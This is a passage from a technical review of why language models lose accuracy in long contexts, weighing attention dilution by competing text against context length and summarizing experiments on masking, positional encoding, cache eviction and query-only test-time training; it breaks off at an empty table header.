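Restoring the evidence's length to the formula raises the whole curve, which remains convex. The evidence's weight increases by a factor of about 125 where distractors dominate the denominator, and its initial decline becomes somewhat gentler where they don't. Including the length also improves the fit for short contexts. With the same margins and 4,000 distractor tokens, the evidence's share of the weight at 10% related passages is 0.79, compared with 0.03 under the published formula.

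A convex attention curve doesn't guarantee a convex accuracy curve. In the example, 89% of the evidence's loss in attention weight occurs in the first 10%, compared with 58% of Llama-3.1-8B's loss in accuracy. If a model needed only a small weight on the evidence to answer correctly, its accuracy could stay flat while the weight fell steeply, then drop later.

### The measured margins

The explanation requires a much larger margin over filler than over related passages. Gao and colleagues measured both margins in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the heads whose attention to the evidence correlates with correct retrieval. They used 50 questions to choose the heads and the other 150 to measure the margins. The margin was about 7 to 10 over filler and 2 to 3 over related passages, and the two differed by 5.83 on average. Since $e^{5.83} \approx 340$, a related token adds about 340 times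 as much to the denominator as a filler token. If related passages made up 10% of the distractors, they would contribute about 97% of the distractors' total.

The factor varies widely around 340. The gap fell from 8.0 with 1% related passages to 4.1 with 90%, which lowers the factor from about 2,980 to 60. Gao and colleagues argue that this strengthens the early drop, since the first related passages have the greatest advantage over filler. It also means that the margins change with the rest of the text, although the lemma treats them as constants.

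The researchers ranked heads by their average raw score on the evidence because attention weights became too small to compute reliably in long contexts. This is a weakness, since adding a constant to all of a head's scores would raise its rank without changing any of its weights. The heads' scores were very similar on the two sets of questions, but a constant offset could also produce that similarity. The chosen heads' much higher scores on the evidence than on filler are a better sign that they distinguish the evidence from at least some other text.

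A passage's average score can also understate how strongly the passage competes. Two tokens with scores of 0 and 6 have an average of 3, but their exponentials sum to 404, ten times the sum for two tokens that both score 3. One well-matched name can therefore make a passage compete more strongly than its average suggests.

All the contexts in this table have 128,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues did not report margins over random Wikipedia passages, but the accuracies suggest that these passages sometimes compete far more strongly than filler does.

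| Model and dataset | All filler | All random | All related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 87.0 | 82.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 70.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 68.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Natural Questions | 91.5 | 91.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, HotpotQA | 90.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |

On HotpotQA, random passages reduced the performance of two of the models as much as related passages did, but on Natural Questions, random passages reduced those models' performance little or not at all.

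### Removing distractors

If related passages make up most of the denominator, removing them should help, and removing anything else should have little effect. Gao and colleagues tested this by shortening a context from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens in two ways. "Filter Hard" starts with 80% related and 20% random passages and removes the related ones. "Filter Random" starts with 20% related and 80% random passages and removes the random ones, so it keeps about 26,000 tokens of related text.

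At context lengths down to 47,000 tokens, the two methods raised accuracy by nearly the same amount in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Filter Hard gave higher accuracy only once it had removed almost all the related text. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from partial filtering comes from the shorter context.

The softmax explanation predicts the difference at the end but not the equal gains before it. If random passages scored as low as filler, shortening the context to 47,000 tokens would reduce the distractors' total by almost 80% under Filter Hard and by about 1% under Filter Random, so the gains should differ. If random passages scored as high as related ones, both methods would reduce the total equally, but replacing random passages with related ones should then do no harm. On Natural Questions, that replacement lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 82.5% to 62.5%, and most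 of the drop came from replacing the first 10%.

The accuracies from the main experiment allow a cleaner test because they cover mixtures with filler, for which the margins are known. Contexts of 128,000 tokens with 20% related passages, 64,000 with 40%, and 32,000 with 80% all hold the same amount of related text. The table averages accuracy over the four datasets.

| Context length | Related share | Related tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, rest filler | Llama-3.1-8B, rest random | Qwen2.5-7B, rest filler | Qwen2.5-7B, rest random |
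|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 80% | 102,000 | 64.1 | 63.4 | 30.8 | 28.3 |
| 128,000 | 20% | 26,000 | 69.5 | 64.5 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| 64,000 | 40% | 26,000 | 76.3 | 73.4 | 54.1 | 49.9 |
| 32,000 | 80% | 26,000 | 75.1 | 73.6 | 56.3 | 53.0 |

At the measured margins, filler accounts for only about 1% of the distractors' total in the second row, or 6% if the gap is as small as 4.1. The last three rows should therefore be almost equal in the filler columns. Instead, removing filler without changing the amount of related text raised accuracy by 5.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 18.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing three quarters of the related text with filler, without shortening the context, raised accuracy by only 5.4 and 6.9 points, respectively.

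Another experiment by Gao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They shortened contexts while keeping the share of related content at 20%, 50% or 80%, and the three accuracy curves largely overlapped. Under the formula, reducing that share from 80% to 20% at a constant length should help about as much as cutting the context to a quarter of its length.

With fixed margins, the softmax denominator explains why the first related passages matter most, but not why shorter contexts help. Competition could still explain the benefit of shorter contexts if the evidence's margin over related passages shrinks as the context grows, for instance because scores depend on position. The lemma would then need margins that vary with length. Alternatively, longer contexts may hurt performance in some way that has little to do with how much weight the distractors receive.

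### Distractors in stronger models

More capable models also lose accuracy when related text is added, though by widely varying amounts. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, by hiding a sentence in essays or scientific papers. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate. The distractors included advice from a college professor and the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with input length.

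Adding one sentence or four hardly changes the context length, so this comparison holds it nearly fixed. When they failed, Claude models tended to report finding no answer, while GPT models often confidently gave a wrong one. Both failures could result from reduced attention to the evidence, but a model could also attend to all the candidates and fail to identify which one answers the question. Chroma built the distractors for each type of text around a single hidden sentence, so the size of the effect may differ for other questions.

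Ghaffari and colleagues compared several kinds of distractors at a fixed context length in three models. Distractors in the same format as the evidence lowered accuracy most.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses. It added distractors to 11 datasets covering document questions, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 9.0%, and misleading passages written by a language model lowered it by 38.3%. The effect of the misleading passages varied widely between datasets. They lowered the model's accuracy from 84.0% to 33.0% on MultihopRAG, which requires facts from several documents, but only from 65.6% to 64.0% on SealQA, another set of document questions.

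The headline figure, a drop of 80.6% for a small DeepSeek model, depends on the use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The model scored 0.8% on one dataset. With the arithmetic mean, its drop is about 45%. Adding the distractors also lengthened the prompts, so comparisons with the clean condition can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

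Lee and colleagues also found that models gave a disproportionate share of attention to distractor tokens, especially when they answered incorrectly. Competition would produce this pattern. However, a model that has already treated a distractor as the evidence will probably keep attending to it while generating its answer, so the extra attention may be a result of the error.

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) matched length more carefully in *MUDDLE*. They asked 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other documents, either related to the source or random. The random documents were taken from the related documents for other questions, so both kinds had the same origin and similar page counts.

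| Model | Source only | 2 related | 2 random | 4 related | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Related documents hurt gpt-5-mini's performance more than random ones did, by 3.0 points with two documents and 4.1 with four, and the combined difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.016$). The other two models show no consistent order. Context lengths were also not matched exactly, as the median context was 11% longer with two related documents than with two random ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate such a small effect from the remaining difference in length.

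These losses are much smaller than those of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, even though the added documents make up most of the text. The models are newer, and the task is also different. The source is a whole document with a median length of 28 pages, so the evidence doesn't have to stand out as a single short passage among a thousand others.

Extra text can also reduce how much a model reasons before answering. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports accuracy losses of 9% to 15% in four recent models when olympiad problems were presented with a long input or as a subtask. The models also used up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average for the same problems. A model that stops reasoning early can get a problem wrong even if its attention heads give the relevant text enough weight.

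## Is it length or competition?

When researchers removed filler from long contexts, accuracy rose even where the filler should have added almost nothing to the softmax denominator. Length may therefore reduce accuracy independently of competition. This can be tested by hiding the added tokens from attention. Hidden tokens still count towards the distance between the evidence and the question, but they add nothing to the denominator and so cannot dilute attention to the evidence.

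### Accuracy with the added text hidden

Du, Tian and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They split each short problem into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens between them. The tasks were adding three of 50 listed variables (VarSum), school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) and short programming problems (HumanEval).

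The added tokens were essay text, whitespace, or tokens masked from attention. In another condition, whitespace came before the evidence, so the question followed the evidence directly. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at 30,000 added tokens.

| Model and task | Original accuracy | Essays between | Whitespace between | Masked tokens between | Whitespace before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
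| Llama, VarSum | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

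(Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the original accuracy varied between runs, most of all for Mistral on GSM8K, from 64.2% to 70.6%.)

With the added tokens masked, the models could attend only to the tokens in the short problem, yet they still lost 8 to 50 points. Dilution by the added text can't explain the loss. But the evidence could still lose attention weight to the question's own tokens, because attention scores in these models depend on the distance between tokens.

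In separate runs, Du and colleagues asked the models to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With essays as filler, Llama recited 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, the same as without filler, but its accuracy on them fell by 24 points. Mistral's recitation score on MMLU, however, fell by 29 points at 30,000 tokens. Recitation shows only that a model can copy the evidence when told to. Its attention heads may attend to the evidence less when it answers, especially on MMLU, where the model had to give the number of an option straight away.

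In one of their examples, a model did fail after retrieving the correct value. With 25,000 spaces in the prompt, it wrote that $x_2$ equals 100, then wrote that it could not work out $x_3 = x_2 + 46$ without the value of $x_2$.

Larger commercial models mostly lost less when whitespace separated the evidence from the question. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K at 30,000 tokens. But a Claude Sonnet model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to answer in the required format.

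Du and colleagues also had Mistral recite the evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. At 26,250 tokens, this raised its GSM8K accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The new prompt removes both the length and the competing text, so the improvement is compatible with either explanation.

### The same text, visible and masked

Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that masking doesn't measure how much length hurts performance. Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on a simple retrieval task. A sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" appears at a random depth in the context, which ends with a request for the river's code.

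Liu kept the evidence, the question and the total length the same and changed only the surrounding filler text. Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler consisted of more statements about secret codes, each for a noun drawn at random from a list of 51. The loss, in nats, is the logarithm of the factor by which the filler reduces the probability of the correct code. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens.

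| Surrounding text | Median loss | Factor by which the probability falls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.004 | 1.004 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Neutral, masked | 1.20 | 3.3 | 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Competing | 4.76 | 117 | 0.11 to 0.21 |

The losses in the first two rows are for random-number filler, and the accuracies cover all three kinds of neutral filler. Masking the random-number filler caused a 46-point loss. The accuracy range for competing text covers lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

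Masking the neutral text does not change the distance between the evidence and the question, so distance alone did not cause the failure here. The model failed when it had nothing to attend to across that distance.

### Gaps between positions

Liu attributes the masking loss to long positional gaps that never occur in training. All the models in these two papers use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, write the score at distance $m$ as

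$$S(m) = \mathrm{Re}\sum_n z_n e^{im\omega_n}$$

Here $z_n$ depends on the content of the query and the key, and $\omega_n$ is the rotation speed of pair $n$. In a typical setup with Llama 3's settings, the fastest pair makes more than 5,215 full turns over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn.

Distance can therefore change which of two tokens scores higher, even if their content stays the same. Suppose a relevant token scores $1 + 2\cos m$ at distance $m$, and an irrelevant one scores 2 at every distance. At distance 0, the relevant token scores 3 and gets 2.7 times the irrelevant token's weight. If both are at distance 3, the relevant token scores −1.0 and gets only a twentieth of the other's weight.

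A model learns to handle such changes in ordinary text, where every position holds a token. Masking the filler leaves the first words of the question with almost no nearby tokens to attend to. Heads that normally attend to recent text must put their weight elsewhere, and no tokens in between can carry information forward from the evidence. Either change could cause errors, but Liu did not test which one does. The effect also depends on the model, since masking worsened the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B's results by only 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

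Du and colleagues also connect their masking results to a positional bias that models learn in training. So the two papers largely agree on a likely cause but disagree about whether it counts as a drawback of length. The visible text is the better comparison for finding out what happens when a document gets longer, because real documents don't have empty positions.

When whitespace came before the evidence, the question followed the evidence directly, so an empty gap between them cannot explain the losses. But whitespace is a poor substitute for ordinary text. Liu tested several kinds of padding on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered 59.1% of MMLU questions correctly without padding. At 4,096 tokens, accuracy was 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with the text masked and 36.0% with visible whitespace. The losses that Du and colleagues found with whitespace may therefore come partly from the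 whitespace itself.

### Attention on the evidence as a predictor

If competition causes retrieval failures, the attention weight left on the evidence should predict them better than length does. For each model, Liu chose the eight heads that gave the evidence the most weight in the short context. The attention mass $a^*$ is the total weight from the last token of the prompt to the evidence, averaged over these eight heads.

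Across 126,473 trials with 512 to 2,048 tokens, $\log(1/a^*)$ explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, while the logarithm of the length explained at most 8%. The table's last two columns separate contexts by whether a competing statement gives the queried noun a different code.

| Model | Variance explained by attention | Variance explained by length | Mean loss, no rival code | Mean loss, at least one |
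|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35% | 3% | 0.175 | 1.812 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58% | 5% | 0.020 | 2.238 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 41% | 7% | 0.022 | 1.381 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 35% | 2% | 0.058 | 2.796 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 8% | 0.344 | 3.239 |

The longest of these contexts was only four times as long as the shortest, which limits how much variance length could explain. But between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, attention still explained 32% of the variance for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% for Llama-3.2-3B, while length explained 2% and 3%.

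In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stays near zero until the attention mass falls to about 0.35, roughly half its value in the short context, and then rises steeply. The fitted slope for this model is 2.22, so halving the attention mass divides the probability of the correct code by about 4.7 on average, rather than by 2 as it would if the two were proportional.

### Rivals that supply another answer

The large losses occur almost entirely in contexts that contain a rival code. Liu writes in the abstract that a single rival statement multiplies the loss by 9 to 110, but those factors compare contexts with no rival to contexts with one or more. Liu reports the effect of exactly one rival for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, where the mean loss rose from 0.03 to 1.37 nats.

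A rival statement takes attention weight from the evidence and also gives the head a wrong answer to copy. Suppose a head copies codes in proportion to their attention weights and the other text contributes nothing.

| Case | Evidence | Rival | Other text | Support for the right code minus the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Neutral text takes half | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
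| A rival takes half | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

The attention mass is the same in the last two cases, but only the rival removes the head's preference for the right code. A correlation between attention mass and loss across contexts with rivals therefore reflects both dilution and the copying of wrong answers. Liu reports that the number of rivals adds at most 4 percentage points to the explained variance once the attention mass is known. This shows that attention mass carries most of the same information as the number of rivals, but not whether dilution or copying raises the loss.

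The task has a more basic problem. If a context gives two codes for the river, the question doesn't specify which is correct, and Liu describes no cue that marks one as the evidence. At 32,768 tokens, the average competing context contains 50.5 rival codes for the queried noun. A model that divided its probability equally among all the codes would then have a loss of $\log 51.5$, or 3.9 nats, even if it read the context perfectly. The table compares this benchmark with the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, scaling the expected number of rivals in proportion to length.

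| Length | Expected rivals | Loss from an equal split | Measured median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 2.82 |
| 16,000 | 25.3 | 3.3 | 3.94 |
| 24,000 | 37.9 | 3.7 | 4.03 |
| 32,000 | 50.5 | 3.9 | 4.76 |

Ambiguity alone could thus account for most of the loss from competing text. These heads probably help copy the code, so the weight they give the evidence helps determine which of several equally valid codes the model outputs. This would explain part of the correlation with attention.

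Experiments on proactive interference, in which earlier information disrupts the recall of later information, avoid this ambiguity. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a randomly interleaved stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "tools", and asked for the latest value of each. Each key had 3 to 400 values. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. As interference increased, the wrong answers shifted from mostly values just before the final update to much older ones, and under heavy interference they were often values that had never appeared.

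Larger models resisted interference better, while the size of a model's context window made no significant difference. Wang and Sun also varied how many of the 46 keys the model had to report while keeping the stream the same length. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 100% accurate with two keys and less than 5% accurate with all 46. This rules out length as the only cause, but the experiment changed only the number of answers the model had to give, not the number of rivals for each answer. Each of the two keys still had at least 124 earlier values in the stream, so many rivals for the same key are not enough to make retrieval fail if the question makes clear which value is correct.

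Order also matters. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compares proactive interference with retroactive interference, in which later information disrupts the recall of earlier information. Proactive interference did more damage in all 39 models tested, and its typical error was to return an early value. The softmax denominator is a sum, so the order of the rivals doesn't affect it, and the asymmetry must come from something else, such as higher scores for early positions.

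### How much dilution is left

Competition did little harm in Liu's task when the context had no rival answer code. In these contexts, mostly short ones with about 40 statements about other nouns, the mean loss was 0.02 to 0.34 nats. Attention mass explained only 2% to 10% of the variance in these losses. Liu also inserted up to five statements that had the same format as the evidence but never used the queried noun. The number of these statements explained less than 0.3% of the variance.

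These results cover short contexts only. Every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival code, so the experiments can't show what thousands of same-format statements about other nouns would do.

Tests with longer neutral text separate length from competition more clearly. Visible neutral filler barely reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's log-probability of the correct code at 32,000 tokens, and it had similarly little effect on three of the other models up to 4,000. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, whose log-probability fell by 0.57 nats at 2,048 tokens, a 43% drop in the probability of the correct code.

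The formula for the evidence's weight gives the margin this robustness requires. If Qwen2.5-1.5B still needs an attention mass of 0.35 at 32,000 tokens, about a dozen evidence tokens with equal scores must score roughly 7.3 above the filler. Researchers measured margins of 7 to 10 for the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, so 7.3 is within that range. Neutral text still dilutes attention to the evidence, but a head with such a margin can tolerate it.

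Dilution may matter more when the competing passages resemble the evidence. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on questions about Wikipedia passages. Each context held one 50-word excerpt with the answer and 19 without it. Those 19 were either all top results of a keyword search for the question, or four top results and 15 low-ranked ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

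| Model | Answer passage alone | 19 strong competitors | 4 strong and 15 weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

Replacing 15 strong competitors with weak ones recovered only 21% of Phi-2's loss and 15% of Qwen's, and Qwen's gain could be due to chance. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, each model recovered about 23%, and both gains were statistically significant. With 80-word excerpts, Qwen's exact-match gain disappeared.

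The rest of the loss could come from the length, the weak passages or the four remaining strong ones, since the first few strong competitors can take most of the evidence's attention weight. The filter removed only passages that contained the correct answer, so the remaining passages could still supply a wrong date or name. Even this experiment therefore does not isolate dilution.

Liu measured attention and loss in the same run but did not intervene on attention. Low attention weight on the evidence may cause the errors, or an earlier step that selected the wrong statement may cause both the low weight and the errors. Telling these apart requires changing the attention weights directly.

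### Reasoning over a long text

Liu found that visible neutral text barely lowers accuracy, but in a task where the model only has to copy a number. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the essays were also visible and unrelated to the problem, but they lowered accuracy in every row of the first table, and by more than masking did in six of the eight. Liu's MMLU replication reproduced the masking loss in two models, at 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens, but it included no visible text beyond 4,096 tokens, so it cannot show how much of that loss comes from the gap.

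In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a GSM8K problem in the middle or at the end of contexts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The filler was neutral prose, other maths problems with worked solutions, or unanswered problems. They tested nine models on 50 problems per condition, but used neutral prose with only five of the models.

With neutral prose, three of the five models had scores at the two positions that differed by at most 4 points at every length. Qwen2.5-7B scored lower in the middle, by 4 points at 8,000 tokens, 29 at 32,000 and 30 at 64,000. The fifth model, GLM-4.7-FlashX, scored 14 points lower in the middle at 64,000 tokens, but the difference was not statistically significant.

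Related filler did much more harm. With 64,000 tokens of worked solutions as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems when they were at the end and 8% when they were in the middle. Three of the four newer models tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, had middle-position accuracy within 4 points of their end-position accuracy with the same filler. But when the filler was unanswered problems, all four lost 16 to 56 points in the middle.

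Many of these errors look like those in the retrieval experiments. Among the first five models, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Repeating the problem at the end of an 8,000-token context restored accuracy to within 4 points of the end position in all nine models. The copy could help because it is close to the answer or because it makes clear which problem to solve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence can't fully separate the effect of position from interference by other questions.

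Adding text before a complete problem did little harm. Qwen2.5-7B solved 94% of problems when 64,000 tokens of worked solutions came before each one, compared with 92% without filler. The remaining effects of length on reasoning are clearest when text separates the problem from the answer, or one part of the problem from another.

Attention scores may explain the difference between reasoning and retrieval. Wu and colleagues examined queries and keys from 49 long-context task settings and found that distance disrupted reasoning mainly by reversing which token scored higher. In retrieval, the main weakness was that scores barely distinguished neighbouring positions. Reversing the scores could reduce the evidence's weight even if the added text contained no strong competitor, so some length effects may still act through the softmax.

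## Changing attention in a trained model

If dilution causes retrieval failures, giving the evidence more attention weight should make those failures rarer. The cleanest test would raise the evidence's score in the heads that retrieve it and change nothing else. Researchers have mostly tried less targeted methods on trained models, partly because in practical use the location of the evidence isn't known in advance. These methods also change other things, which limits what their results can show about the cause of the failures.

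### Lowering the softmax temperature

A softmax temperature $\tau$ below 1 widens the gaps between scores. Gao and colleagues lowered $\tau$ to 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B, on Natural Questions contexts that mixed related passages with filler.

The change should increase the evidence's weight if the evidence has the highest score. In the earlier example with 128,000 distractor tokens, it raises the margins from 8.5 to 9.4 and from 2.5 to 2.8. The evidence's weight rises from 0.83 to 0.93 when all the distractors are filler, and from 0.10 to 0.13 when 10% are related passages.

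Instead, accuracy fell at every share of related passages. Gao and colleagues explain that the model was trained at a temperature of 1, so changing the temperature at test time disrupts what it learned, even if the evidence gets more weight. They note that temperature changes usually work only when the model can adapt to them during training. Models pretrained with a different normalization avoid this mismatch.

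This explanation is plausible. If disruption can outweigh the benefit of sharper attention, accuracy could fall even when dilution is harmful, so the experiment provides little evidence about dilution. It does provide evidence against lowering the temperature as a simple remedy.

The evidence may not even have gained weight. Differentiating the logarithm of a weight with respect to $1/\tau$ gives

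$$\frac{\partial \log a_i}{\partial (1/\tau)} = s_i - \sum_j a_j s_j$$

so a token gains weight only if its score exceeds the attention-weighted average score. In the example with a sink, the evidence and a distractor, the scores are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, and their weighted average is 1.40. Lowering the temperature to 0.9 raises the sink's weight from 0.60 to 0.63 and lowers the evidence's from 0.30 to 0.29. Gao and colleagues report accuracy at 0.9 but no attention weights. Changing the temperature only in the retrieval heads, and measuring the evidence's weight there, would be a better test.

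### Removing tokens from the cache

Most eviction methods are designed to delete cached keys and values while changing the output as little as possible. *Make Each Token Count* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that deleting the right entries can instead improve the output, because it removes competitors from the softmax denominator.

They call the tokens that help with the next prediction the useful set $U$, and define dilution as the weight on everything else:

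$$\delta = 1 - \sum_{i \in U} a_i$$

This is also the distance between full attention and attention restricted to the useful tokens. Restricting attention masks the distractors, so each useful token's weight grows from $a_i$ to $a_i^* = a_i/(1-\delta)$. The useful tokens gain $\delta$ in total, and the distractors lose $\delta$. The total variation distance between two sets of weights is half the sum of their absolute differences, which gives

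$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |a_i^* - a_i| = \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta + \delta) = \delta$$

In the three-token example, where only the evidence is useful, $\delta$ is 0.7. Because $\delta$ does not depend on values, a sink and a wrong answer with the same weight add equally to it, even though the wrong answer may do much more harm.

Suppose eviction keeps a fraction $\rho_U$ of the useful tokens' total exponential and a fraction $\rho_D$ of the distractors'. The new dilution $\delta'$ then satisfies

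$$\frac{\delta'}{1-\delta'} = \frac{\rho_D}{\rho_U}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Dilution falls whenever eviction keeps a larger fraction of the useful total than of the distractors' total. If $\delta$ is 0.9 and eviction keeps 80% of the useful total and 10% of the distractors' total, $\delta'$ is 0.53. By this measure, attention has improved, but if the evicted 20% of the useful total included a fact that the answer requires, extra weight on the remaining tokens cannot replace it.

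Bui and colleagues choose what to keep by training small networks, called retention gates, to predict how long each token will stay useful to each head. The gates share their last layer, so their scores are comparable across the model. The model can then keep the highest-scoring entries from any layer or head within a single memory budget. The model's own weights stay fixed. The table shows performance as a percentage of the full-cache score for seven image and video reasoning tests with Qwen3-VL-8B and a dialogue test with Qwen3-VL-4B.

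| Entries kept per head, on average | Image and video reasoning | Dialogue about images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 103.3% | not reported |
| 512 | 103.7% | 114.5% |
| 256 | 101.5% | 108.3% |
| 128 | 98.3% | 104.1% |
| 64 | 81.4% | not reported |

With 512 entries, nearly all the gain on reasoning came from three of the seven tests, where scores rose by 3.2 to 6.3 points. The other four changed by less than half a point. The dialogue score, which another language model assigned, rose from 3.57 to 4.09. Eviction did not improve an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on short questions about images, but it kept 99.4% to 99.9% of the model's full-cache performance.

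A smaller denominator alone does not produce these gains. With 1,024 entries per head, four methods that choose tokens by simple rules reached only 58% to 74% of the full-cache reasoning score. How the new method selects tokens also matters. With 256 entries per head, it scored 51.6% on a set of visual maths problems, compared with 48.7% for the full cache. Without the shared last layer, its score fell to 40.1%.

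Some of the gain may come from the gates' extra training rather than from the change in attention weights. The gates learned partly from the full model's predictions and partly from the correct continuations of training texts, so they could pick up information about the task that the full-cache model never received. For the dialogue test, the training data came from the same source as the benchmark. Training similar gates without a memory limit would help show how much of the gain comes from this extra training. The benchmarks also don't mark which tokens are useful, so the gains can't be compared directly with a fall in $\delta$.

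### Updating the queries on the given text

Bansal and colleagues use the term "score dilution" for the evidence's loss of weight as competitors accumulate. Their remedy, query-only test-time training, briefly trains the model on the text it has to read:

1. The model reads the whole context once and stores every layer's keys and values.
2. The method picks a random span of 128 tokens from the context and measures how well the model predicts each next token in it, using the stored keys and values.
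3. It adjusts only the matrices that produce queries, to improve those predictions.
4. After 32 such updates, the adjusted model answers the question. The next text starts again from the original weights.

Training all the weights would change the keys and values, so the model would have to recompute them for the whole context at every step. Bansal and colleagues calculate that one such step on 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens. Updating only the query matrices leaves the key and value matrices unchanged, so the model can reuse its stored keys and values. These are exact only in the first layer, because keys and values in later layers depend on the output of earlier attention heads, which the new queries would change. The method deliberately keeps the old keys and values fixed while it adjusts the queries.

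The argument that this counteracts dilution starts from a loss of $-\log a_*$, where $a_*$ is the evidence's weight. Each score changes with the query at the rate $k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_q(-\log a_*) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Bigl(\sum_j a_j k_j - k_*\Bigr)$$

A step against this gradient moves the query towards the evidence's key $k_*$ and away from the attention-weighted average of the keys. For a small enough step, the evidence's weight rises unless $k_*$ equals that average.

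But the method doesn't use this loss, because that would require knowing which token is the evidence. Instead, it trains the model to predict random spans of the context. The gradient of that loss with respect to a token's score contains the factor $a_k(v_k - o)$, which is tiny when the token has little weight. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that training helps when the evidence is already badly diluted. Any benefit must come from queries becoming better at searching this particular text in general.

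The table shows substantial gains in average scores on two collections of long-text tasks. The reasoning baseline generated up to 8,192 tokens before answering, which Bansal and colleagues estimate takes as much computation as the 32 updates.

| Model and benchmark | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Query updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, LongBench-v2 | 25.4 | 26.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongBench-v2 | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 |
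| Qwen3-8B, LongBench-v2 | 32.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ZeroScrolls | 18.3 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ZeroScrolls | 18.4 | 23.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ZeroScrolls | 24.1 | 30.0 | 34.6 |

Performance improved more on questions about several documents than on most summarization tasks, as expected if the updates mainly help retrieval. The reasoning baseline may have used more computation than the updates, because the paper's timing tests match the updates to only 85 to 1,365 reasoning tokens in Qwen3-4B. However, the updates had the advantage of a learning rate chosen for each dataset on held-out examples.

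### Attention mass and accuracy together

Bansal and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen3-4B on two artificial tasks: finding an error in a log of bank transactions and finding a one-line bug in code. Attention mass here means the total weight on the target tokens, averaged over all layers and heads. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, followed by attention mass.

| Task and context length | Written reasoning | Reasoning without rotary encoding | Query updates |
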